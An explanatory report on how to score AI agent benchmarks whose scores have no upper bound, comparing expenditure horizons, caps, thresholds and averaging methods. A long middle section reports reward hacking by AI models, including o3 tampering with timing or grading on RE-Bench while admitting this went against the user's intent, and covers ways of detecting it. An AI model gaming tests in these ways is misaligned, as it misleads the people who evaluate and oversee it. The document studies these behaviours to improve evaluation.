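METR first estimated how much people had to spend for each further 1% of speed. Two leading contributors reported about 14 hours of work per 1% on six of their records. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates for the contributors' six records were too low, so METR multiplied its figures by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

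The human estimate leaves out the cost of computing, while the agents' budgets include it. This probably makes little difference. Each of the two contributors spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, or roughly $300 per record, whereas the 24 hours of labour for a typical record of theirs would cost $3,600. A larger omission is the work of outside researchers whose published ideas some contributors used.

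METR then let six AI models work on a program that took about 86 seconds, with up to $10,000 per run for the model and its experiments. It reran the agents' apparent improvements many times because training times vary at random. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons from about $600 to $3,300.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. Human work costing that much yields a speedup of about 1.3%, so the agent had achieved roughly that by then. It then fell behind the human rate, reaching about 1.5% by the end of its run, while $10,000 of human work would be expected to yield 4%.

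The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only part of these gains. The acceptable changes made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, or 0.9%, and about half of GPT-5.5's 1% speedup. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data but described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

#### Does it solve the problem of scores above 1?

The expenditure horizon compares an agent with the rate at which people make progress, so unlike the normalized score, it doesn't depend on where one expert happened to stop. If METR had instead set an expert solution at 1, Opus 4.8 would have scored 1.5 and looked better than an expert if that expert had made the program 1% faster, but would have scored 0.15 if the expert had made it 10% faster.

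It does depend heavily on the estimate of that rate, however.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are ten times as expensive, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 120 times as long. METR argues that the ranking of models is roughly stable. Opus 4.8 leads under two of the three assumptions, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead under the first. The dollar figures are best read as rough magnitudes, and METR calls its estimate of human cost highly uncertain.

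The horizon also measures the wrong point for some purposes. At the horizon, the agent and the person are equally good value. An employer would stop using the agent earlier, once a person would make more progress with the next dollar. Suppose an agent achieves a 1.2% speedup for $1,000, and people would need $3,000 to do the same. The agent has saved $2,000, even if its horizon is $3,300. METR says this saving reflects economic value somewhat better, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

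The biggest problem with the expenditure horizon is that it doesn't exist once agents become better than people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. Agents that far exceed the expert reference are the most likely to reach this point, so the measure can fail where a better unit would be most useful.

RE-Bench may be close to that point. METR notes that in the original 2024 results, agents did better than people when given little time and worse when given more. But if Gemini 3.1 Pro scores as high in 32 hours as people do in 64, it is still ahead at 32 hours, and people would overtake it only later, if at all. Finding out when would require longer attempts by both agents and people.

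For agents that always outperform humans, METR suggests another measure: the human cost of reaching a given score divided by the agent's cost of reaching it. If a result costs $5,000 in human work and $500 with an agent, the ratio is 10. This ratio can be calculated even if the curves never cross. But it can vary with the target score, and it is undefined for a result that no person has achieved at any price. For such results, METR proposes reporting how much an agent must spend for each further 1% of improvement.

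People averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench with 64 hours of work per task, which would cost $9,600 per task at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Google hasn't published what its agent's 16 attempts cost, so it's unclear whether the agent was cheaper than people for the same score.

The NanoGPT results are already dated. In an article on the new metric, The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since then. The trial also covered only agents working alone. METR expects that a person using an agent well would beat either one working alone, but it has no data on this for NanoGPT. In an earlier METR study, people sometimes did worse with AI help than without it.

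## How can a better solution be told from an exploited scorer?

When a test has no maximum score, its highest scores come from both the best solutions and the best exploits. Best-of-k scoring makes an exploit more likely to decide the result, because the exploit needs to succeed in only one attempt. If 5% of an agent's attempts end in an undetected exploit that beats all its honest scores, the highest-scoring of 16 attempts is an exploit 56% of the time.

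Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *SpecBench*, which tests agents on building large programs. An agent made many versions of a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), and a search procedure kept the version that passed the most visible tests. One version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure instead chose a version that only returned stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the hidden ones.

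### o3's exploits on RE-Bench

METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its 2025 release and found reward hacking in every run of one RE-Bench task, Optimize LLM Foundry. The table compares RE-Bench with HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks.

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Programming contests in Rust | 12 | 28 | 43% |
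| Optimize a Kernel | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| RE-Bench total | 39 | 128 | 30% |
| HCAST total | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

Some of o3's solutions reused an existing answer instead of computing one, and others interfered with the timing or the grading. METR reports that reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. (The raw counts give about 41.)

METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench than on HCAST because it could read the entire scoring code there. This made the scorer easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different agent software. Part of the gap could also come from how METR looked for hacks, since it read every run on the three RE-Bench tasks in the table but relied on an AI monitor to pick out suspicious runs on HCAST.

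A misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain all of these exploits. After one of them, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR knows of only one human participant who used an exploit of this kind, even though it paid participants for high scores. A few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting their clock late. A score of 1.3 therefore needs more checking when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a person.

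### Searching the highest scores

METR first read the RE-Bench runs with unusually high scores. When it found reward hacking on a task, it read all of o3's runs on that task. This turned up many more cases, because many attempts at reward hacking had failed and so hadn't produced a high score.

METR couldn't find exploits in HCAST by looking for unusually high scores. HCAST caps all scores at 1, and many of its tasks score only success or failure, so a successful exploit gets the same score as a correct solution. METR instead had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the runs and flag suspicious ones for people to review.

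To compare the two methods, METR applied both to a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| High score gave it away | 2 | 1 |
| High score did not give it away | 2 | unknown |

Both methods found two of the five known exploits, one method alone found two more, and the other alone found one. If the methods worked independently, they would have missed about one more exploit (1 × 2 ÷ 2). But they probably aren't independent, because both would miss an exploit with an ordinary score and no obvious signs in the text. METR warns that its counts may be a significant underestimate.

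Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 runs are exploits. A cap on scores limits how much they can raise the average, but it also removes the high scores that would have revealed them.

| Score | Genuine runs | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 760 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 180 | 25 |
| Above 2 | 10 | 25 |

A tester who reads the 35 runs that score above 2 will find half of the exploits. If scores are capped at 1, those 35 runs look the same as the 205 runs that scored between 1 and 2. The tester would then have to read all 240, which would reveal every exploit but take about seven times as much work.

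Designers can avoid this problem by keeping the uncapped scores, checking the highest ones, and applying the cap only when they calculate the average. This doesn't help on a pass-or-fail task, where no score can be higher than a pass.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal an exploit, whatever the score. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier that looks for signs of reward hacking in o3's reasoning. OpenAI ran it on a subset of 2,752 past queries and sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases along with 10 random ones. METR confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking. This method works only while models write down what they are doing, and METR cautions that developers who penalize models for detected exploits may teach them to hide their exploits instead.

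### What to do with a disqualified run

Once testers find an exploit, they can score the run 0, drop it, rerun it or remove the whole task. Suppose an agent makes four runs on each of three tasks and averages 0.8 and 0.6 on the first two. On the third, it scores 0.1, 0.3, 5 and 5, and the last two runs are exploits.

| Treatment of the two exploits | Third task | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 2.60 | 1.33 |
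| Not detected, cap at 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Score them 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drop them | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Rerun them (new scores 0 and 0.2) | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Remove the task | none | 0.70 |

**Scoring the runs 0** measures how much usable work the agent delivers, but it can understate the agent's ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. As with missing results, a 0 also beats an honest attempt with a negative score. With best-of-k scoring, the 0 often doesn't lower the agent's result. The agent's best valid score on the third task is 0.3 whether the exploits count as 0 or are excluded.

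**Dropping the disqualified runs** measures how well the agent does when it doesn't cheat, but assumes those runs would otherwise have gone about as well as the others. That is doubtful if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, because the dropped runs would then be the ones most likely to fail. If every run on a task is a successful exploit, no runs are left to average.

The choice between these two rules can change a result severalfold. METR (2026) had to make this choice when estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that have no normalized score. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time.

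| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Dropping the cheating runs instead made the estimate six times as long and extended the interval to more than five years of full-time work, because several of the most informative long tasks had no runs left. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

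Rerunning provides real data where it was missing, but it can be expensive. METR tried adding four different instructions to Optimize LLM Foundry and recorded how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack.

| Added instruction | Share of 20 attempts with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
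| Take no shortcuts, because the script will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two attempts, so none of the instructions clearly helped. If 80% of attempts are exploits, a tester needs five attempts on average to get one genuine run, and 20 if the rate is 95%. Every extra attempt is also another chance for an exploit to go undetected.

Warning a model that cheating will lead to disqualification might work better. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated METR's experiment with o3. An AI judge found reward hacking in all ten runs. Telling o3 that it had to train its own model made no difference, but the disqualification warning reduced the number to three in ten.

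A drop that large would rarely happen by chance, even with so few runs. But the participant had tried the judge on only a few examples, so the judge may have missed less obvious exploits. Reward hacking also returned when the participant rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague. If a warning works, testers should give it to every agent from the start, because an agent that gets it only on a rerun has taken a different test from the others.

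**Removing the task** gives the cheating agent in the example its highest average, 0.70, because it cheated on the task it was worst at. An honest agent that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.25 averages 0.55. It beats the cheating agent if exploited runs count as 0, are left out of the average or are replaced by reruns. It loses if the designer removes the third task only for the cheating agent. If the designer removes the task for both, they tie at 0.70, and the honest agent gets no credit for doing better on it.

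### Restricted MLM and the definition of cheating

These rules require testers to decide which runs to disqualify, and METR couldn't do so consistently on RE-Bench's Restricted MLM task. Agents have to build a language model using only a small set of permitted operations. Many agents used forbidden operations, which the scorer doesn't always catch, and often got very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break such rules for a higher score or had forgotten them, so it left the task out of its count of o3's reward hacking.

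A solution that uses forbidden operations hasn't solved the task, so its score is invalid and shouldn't count toward the average, even if the agent made an honest mistake. Why the agent used them matters to someone who wants to know whether the agent can be trusted.

On the Rust programming task, by contrast, agents often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because they looked like habits learned in training. The attempts couldn't raise the scores, so the scores needed no correction. The 30% in METR's table therefore measures o3's behaviour, and the share of its RE-Bench scores that were invalid could be quite different.

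Restricted MLM is also the task that Lifland and Jurkovic left out of their forecast because Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on it. Reruns wouldn't have helped, since METR hadn't found a prompt that made the model attempt the task honestly. Leaving the task out for every model keeps the comparison fair, but the forecast then doesn't cover that kind of work.

The same reasoning would have made it hard to keep Optimize LLM Foundry once METR published its o3 results, two months after the forecast. If designers remove a task whenever a leading model reliably exploits it, a test with seven tasks will soon have too few left.

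### Reading the solution

Exploits don't always produce the highest scores. GSO, a test in which models speed up real software, used GPT-5 to compare each model's changes with an expert's. GPT-5 judged several times whether the changes were a hack, and the majority answer counted. On average, about 30% of a model's attempts were hacks, including 18% that passed all the tests of whether the software still worked. Some models removed features to save time, and others wrote code that was fast only on the test data.

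Few of these hacks were fast enough to meet GSO's strict standard for success. At that threshold, only 1–5% of attempts were hacks, so a tester who read only the fastest solutions would have missed most of the hacks. This small share still affected the ranking, as o3 fell from second place to sixth when the designers penalized hacks.

The models in that audit date from 2025, but newer ones also exploit tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the software company Cursor had an AI model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing and extending software. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, while Zhao and colleagues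 found less cheating in stronger models.

An AI judge has the same weakness as METR's monitor, because people have to tell it what counts as a hack and check its verdicts. METR notes that a human reviewer may also need specialist knowledge to tell a clever optimization from a brittle trick.

### Testing the solution in real use

Testers can avoid some of these judgements by using the solution for its real purpose. For example, agents often try to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a graphics processor. The test times the kernel on its own, but the kernel is meant to make AI training faster, so testers can put it into a real training program and measure whether training speeds up.

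In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint in an appendix, 73.8% of kernel optimizations were faster in isolation but didn't speed up training. The share grew as agents spent longer on a kernel, from 26.4% after 10 rounds of changes to 57.8% after 100. The agents seem to have found most of the real improvements early and then gained more and more from quirks of the test. A high score after a long search therefore needs more checking than the same score after a short one.

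Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues used a similar check in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a September 2026 study of an agent that rewrites its own code. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2% faster in isolation and either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

| Agent | Combinations that counted as hacks | Share |
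|---|---|---|
| Original version | 21 of 38 | 55% |
| After 47 rewrites | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| After 85 rewrites | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Agent built by people | 15 of 38 | 39% |

The selection process did not reward the agent for hacking less. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the final version's lead over the human-built agent is only three combinations, which could easily be chance.

The check measures whether a speedup holds up outside the test, regardless of the agent's intent, so a kernel written in good faith counts as a hack if it works well only on the test's input. A kernel that works as intended might also count as a hack if the comparison uses the speed of the whole training program. For example, if a kernel takes up 20% of the training time and an agent makes it twice as fast, training takes 90% as long as before. That is a speedup of about 11%, much less than half of the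 kernel's own speedup of 100%.

It would be simpler to score kernels by normalizing the training speedup itself. A kernel that doesn't speed up training would then score about 0, and nobody would have to decide whether it was a hack. But running training takes longer than timing a kernel, and agents could learn to exploit the new measurement too.

### Ceilings as plausibility checks

An estimated ceiling gives testers a rough idea of which scores are too high to be legitimate. On Optimize LLM Foundry, a script that skipped the training and finished in five seconds would score about 3.5. That is well above the highest ceiling for any RE-Bench task, so a tester would know to look at it.

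This works only because RE-Bench uses the logarithm of the runtime. If it used seconds, the five-second script would score 1.43, not far above the 1.23 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47-second script. A scale with a natural upper limit can hide an exploit much as a cap does.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47-second result is worth questioning because it came on the task where o3 cheated in every run. Its score of 1.60 is within the range of RE-Bench's ceilings, so the score alone isn't suspicious. But an exploit is still possible, because a script could skip only part of the work and finish in a believable time.

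A ceiling that is set too low can also make real progress look suspect. If someone had estimated at the start of the NanoGPT speedrun that no program could finish in less than ten minutes, every later record below ten minutes would have looked like cheating. RE-Bench's ceilings are only guesses, so a capable agent may also exceed them honestly.

Physical limits are more reliable, since no program can move data faster than the hardware allows. But these limits also depend on assumptions about the method. A minimum runtime based on the number of calculations no longer applies once an agent finds a method that needs fewer calculations. A score that beats such a limit is therefore a reason to read the code and test the solution in real use, but it isn't enough to disqualify the solution.

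## When is it better not to average normalized scores?

Designers need a floor or a cap mainly because extreme scores distort an average. They can avoid that problem by counting successes, plotting the whole range of scores, averaging speedups or publishing raw results. But each method loses other information, and some have a built-in floor or cap.

### Counting successes

The designer uses a threshold to count each score as a success or a failure, then publishes the share of successes. A single extreme score can't outweigh the rest, because a score of −13.5 counts as just one failure and a score of 30 as just one success.

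METR's estimates of time horizons depend on such a threshold. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fit this curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals ½ at 0, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h.

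RE-Bench gives continuous scores, and its human participants had no target score. Kwa and colleagues therefore count an agent's run as a success if it reaches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task. This threshold is probably below the expert reference on most tasks, since the median person scored 0.66 after eight hours. Even so, many of the people whose scores went into the average would have failed to reach it.

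When the paper came out, agents were still below this level, so most of their partial progress on RE-Bench became 0. A run that came close to the human average counted the same as one that submitted nothing.

In its half of the 2024 test of o1, the UK AI Safety Institute used a fixed success threshold of 0.8 for the two tasks with continuous scores, debugging a training run and removing duplicates from a dataset. According to US AISI and UK AISI, o1 succeeded in one of 20 attempts at the first task and none of ten at the second, and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same results. These success rates would be the same whether the failed attempts scored 0.79 or 0. Using one threshold for every task is also simple but arbitrary, since 0.8 may be easy to reach on one task and nearly impossible on another.

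*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the test of speeding up real software, counts a solution as a success if it works correctly and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. The expert cut the invented script's running time from 300 seconds to 100, so a successful solution must run in about 105.3 seconds or less. An agent that gets it down to 106 seconds fails, just like one that leaves it at 300.

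Random variation in timing can decide whether a solution near such a sharp limit passes. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a common system for running many agent tests, reports that the experts' own solutions passed only 89 of GSO's 102 tasks. The other 13 failed because their timings varied too much. An agent that reproduced every expert solution might therefore score about 87% instead of 100%.

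A threshold at "no improvement" is even more sensitive to noise. The AlgoTune benchmark measures how much agents speed up 154 numerical programs. AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune*, a page in a Stanford database of test results, counts a speedup of at least 1.0 as a success and anything lower as a failure. A 1% speedup therefore counts the same as a 100-fold speedup, and a missing result counts the same as a 1% slowdown. An agent that submitted a copy of the reference program would pass about half the time by luck.

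### Success rates on RE-Bench

The same database has RE-Bench success rates, taken from METR's published run logs. The table shows some of the models in AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*.

| Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.0% |
| o3 | 19.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |

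Claude Opus 4.6's success rate matches 38 successes in 39 runs, so the much stronger models released since can beat it by at most 2.6 percentage points. A threshold therefore saturates just as a cap does. On RE-Bench the threshold is the human average, which is probably below 1 on most tasks, so it saturates sooner than a cap at 1 would. The success rate also fails to distinguish models at the bottom of the scale. Ten models have a rate of exactly 0, including GPT-2 and GPT-4o, which are far apart in ability.

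Best-of-k scoring probably explains most of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's 35% and the average of 1.04 or 1.13 from Google's tests. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time.

The choice of threshold can also reverse a comparison. Agent A from the earlier example scores 0.9 on all five tasks, while agent B scores 2.5, 1.3, 0.7, 0.2 and −1.5. With a threshold of 0.8, A succeeds on all five tasks and B on two. With a threshold of 1, A succeeds on none and B still succeeds on two.

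### Performance profiles

A designer can avoid choosing a threshold by publishing a performance profile, the curve from the Atari comparison that shows the share of results above each possible score.

B's profile is a descending staircase. It starts at 100%, because every score is above −2, and drops to 80% at −1.5. It stays there past 0, then drops to 60% at 0.2, 40% at 0.7, 20% at 1.3 and 0% at 2.5. A's profile has a single step, from 100% to 0% at 0.9.

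The two curves cross at 0.9. To the left of that point, A's curve is never below B's, so A is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid poor results. To the right, B's curve is higher until both reach 0%, so B suits someone who wants a few outstanding results.

The profile also shows how much a floor or a cap would change the average. B has a negative score, so its average is the area under the curve to the right of 0 minus the area between the curve and the 100% line to the left of 0, which is 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64. A floor at 0 removes the second area, and a cap at 1 removes the part of the first area beyond 1.

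Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting individual runs instead of each task's average, partly because this makes the curve more reliable when there are few runs. Plotting individual runs also shows variation that averaging hides. An agent that scores 0.7 and 1.3 in two runs at a task beats the expert in one of them, but a curve of task averages would show only a single score of 1.0.

A profile's main drawback is that it doesn't rank methods whose curves cross, and many readers want a ranking. It also doesn't show which tasks went badly. With only five tasks, each step is 20 percentage points high, so one lucky result can shift part of a curve by that much.

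Some designers publish a few points on the curve instead of the whole curve. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on speeding up 32 scientific programs and reports how often each agent reached speedups of 1.25 and 2. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra both reached 1.25 on 75% of the programs, but Astra reached 2 on 53% and Terra on 25%.

GSO also varied its threshold. With no speed requirement, Claude 4.0 produced a correct solution on 70% of tasks and o4-mini on 45%. At the standard threshold of 95% of the expert's speedup, every model succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. The standard threshold therefore hid most of the difference between these two models, though that difference was mainly in how often they wrote correct code.

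### Averaging speedups

When every task is scored on running time, designers can skip normalization and average the speedups. A speedup is the old time divided by the new one, so 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

The arithmetic mean works badly for speedups. Suppose an agent makes one program twice as fast and another half as fast. The speedups of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, so the agent seems to have made the programs 25% faster. But measured against the agent's versions, the original programs have speedups of 0.5 and 2, so they also seem 25% faster.

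Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argue that the arithmetic mean of normalized results leads to mistaken conclusions. They recommend the geometric mean instead, which for two speedups is the square root of their product. In the example, this mean is 1 in both directions. More generally, the geometric mean ranks computers or agents the same way whichever one is the reference.

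Another option is the harmonic mean, which averages the inverses of the speedups and then inverts the result. Epoch AI reports that AlgoTune uses it for its headline score. For speedups of 0.5 and 8, the arithmetic mean is 4.25 and the geometric mean is 2, but the harmonic mean is about 0.94, which indicates a slight slowdown.

| Mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (0.5 + 8) ÷ 2 | 4.25 |
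| Geometric | √(0.5 × 8) | 2.00 |
| Harmonic | 2 ÷ (1/0.5 + 1/8) | 0.94 |

If both programs originally took 100 seconds, they now take 200 and 12.5 seconds. The total has risen from 200 seconds to 212.5, a speedup of 0.94, which equals the harmonic mean of the two speedups. The harmonic mean is therefore the right summary for someone who runs programs that originally took equally long. But if the first program originally took 10 seconds and the second 190, the total would fall from 200 seconds to 43.75, a speedup of 4.6.

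Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, argues against the geometric mean with an example of two computers. One runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and the other runs them in 10 and 100. The geometric mean rates the computers equal, although the first takes 1,001 seconds to run both programs and the second takes 110. Smith concludes that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". This objection is convincing for a company that knows its workload, but less so for a test made up of unrelated tasks, because their total running time mostly reflects which tasks the designers happened to pick.

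GSO uses the harmonic mean to combine the timings within each task because a geometric mean can hide severe slowdowns. Speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 have a geometric mean of 10 but a harmonic mean of 0.2. The harmonic mean can also hide slowdowns, though. Liu and colleagues point out that speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 1.5.

The choice between the two means also changes which agent leads in Accelerate Bench. The harmonic means below are calculated from the average share of runtime saved. For example, an agent that saves 67.4% on average takes 32.6% of the original time, so its harmonic mean speedup is 1 ÷ 0.326 = 3.07.

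| Agent | Runtime saved | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.07 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 2.46 | 3.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2.42 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 1.74 | 2.47 |

Sonnet leads by the harmonic mean and Opus by the geometric mean, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3 also switch places. The harmonic mean gives more weight to tasks with little or no speedup. Opus had three such tasks because its provider's safety system stopped the runs.

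These averages don't remove the problem at the ends of the scale. The harmonic mean limits the effect of large gains, much as a cap does. If one of two programs stays at its original speed, the harmonic mean can never exceed 2, however fast the other becomes. But a single severe slowdown can dominate the harmonic mean. With 153 speedups of 2 and one of 0.01, it is 0.87.

Designers often handle slowdowns by setting a floor on the score. Liu and colleagues count every incorrect or slower program as a speedup of 1. *AscendGYM* (2026), a test of speeding up code for Huawei's AI chips, keeps the reference version when an agent finds no improvement. With a floor of 1, the speedups of 0.5 and 8 become 1 and 8, which raises their geometric mean from 2 to 2.83 and their harmonic mean from 0.94 to 1.78.

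The geometric and harmonic means don't work on normalized scores, which can be zero or negative. A single score of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Negative scores can give meaningless results. Two scores of −1.5 have a product of 2.25, whose square root is 1.5, so the geometric mean turns two bad results into a positive score. The harmonic mean of −0.5 and 0.6 is −6, far below either score. Speedups avoid these problems because they are ratios of running times, which are always positive.

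Speedups suit tasks that measure runtime, but only two of RE-Bench's seven tasks do, and a win rate or a model's error has no obvious equivalent of "twice as fast". Averaging speedups over the starting solution also leaves out the expert's result, so a speedup of 3 could be far better or far worse than the expert's.

### Replacing a beaten reference

When agents regularly beat the reference solution, designers can replace it with a stronger one that scores 1, as Atari researchers did with world records. Suppose the agent's 60-second version of the invented script becomes the new reference. Its score falls from 1.2 to 1, the old expert solution's score falls from 1 to 0.83, and a 150-second version's score falls from 0.75 to 0.63.

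On a single task, this divides every old score by 1.2, so anyone can convert the old results. An average over several tasks is harder to convert, because each task has its own factor. In the next table, the designer replaces the reference on task 1 with a solution that scores 2 on the old scale.

| Agent | Task 1 (old) | Task 2 | Old average | Task 1 (new) | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
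| C | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

C led before the change and D leads after it, although neither agent did anything differently. A reader who compares C's old 0.80 with a newer agent's 0.60 would also draw the wrong conclusion. The designer can fix this by recalculating every old average, which requires the old results for each task.

Liu and colleagues show the effect on real results from an earlier round with 12 agents. They changed the reference from the starting program to the fastest correct version that any agent had produced, then recalculated the harmonic means. GPT-6 Astra fell from first to second, and Kimi K3 fell from eleventh to last. Kimi K3 had achieved no speedup on a program that another agent had made 89 times as fast, and that one failure now outweighed most of its other results. The ranking by geometric mean did not change,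 because changing the reference divides every agent's geometric mean by the same number.

Using the best observed result as the reference can also give trivial and enormous improvements the same score. In the same round, the best speedup was 89 on one program and 1.002 on another, and both would score 1 on a normalized scale.

The scale also changes whenever someone sets a new record. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) sets the best observed result to 1 on each of 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks. No method in its performance profiles can exceed 1, and the value of a method's curve at 1 shows on how many tasks it matched the best result. If a later method set a record on a task, the other methods' scores on that task would fall.

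Changing the tasks causes similar breaks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its time-horizon test from 170 tasks to 228, partly because the latest models could already do most of the old ones. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Models must be run again on new tasks, and METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. If designers change only the reference, they can recalculate old scores without new runs, provided they kept the raw results.

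### Raw scores

A raw score is still easy to interpret after agents outperform the expert. One ALE-Bench contest problem asks for a program that draws a polygon around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) compares published scores for this problem, which are totals over 150 test cases.

| Solution | Score |
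|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Max | 589,508 |
| TTT-Discover (AI) | 567,062 |
| Human winner of the contest | 566,997 |
| ShinkaEvolve (AI) | 561,511 |

GPT-6 Astra Max beat the human winner by 22,511 points (about 4%), or roughly 150 more fish per test case after subtracting the sardines. TTT-Discover beat the winner by only 65 points. If scores were normalized to the human winner's and capped at 1, both AIs would score 1. The raw scores keep the difference between them visible, and a future score of 600,000 can be added to the same table without recalculating anything.

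Liang and colleagues caution that these four results aren't directly comparable with their own, which come from agents using Claude Opus 5. Those agents averaged 571,927 over ten runs with one set of instructions and 511,544 with another.

Their second task limits the score at a record instead. The agent packs circles into a square, and its score rises by 1 each time the relative gap to the best known packing shrinks by a factor of ten, up to a maximum of 7. A packing that falls short of the record by one part in ten million already scores 7, so an agent that sets a new record can't score any higher. Some of the packings did beat existing records, but readers can see this only in the raw results.

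Raw scores can still have a floor. In the fish problem, a polygon that encloses far more sardines than mackerel scores 0 on that test case instead of a negative number. A raw score such as 589,508 is also hard to interpret without other results for comparison. Raw scores can't be meaningfully added across problems either, because there is no fixed rate for converting 22,511 points in the fish problem into seconds saved or percentage points of accuracy.
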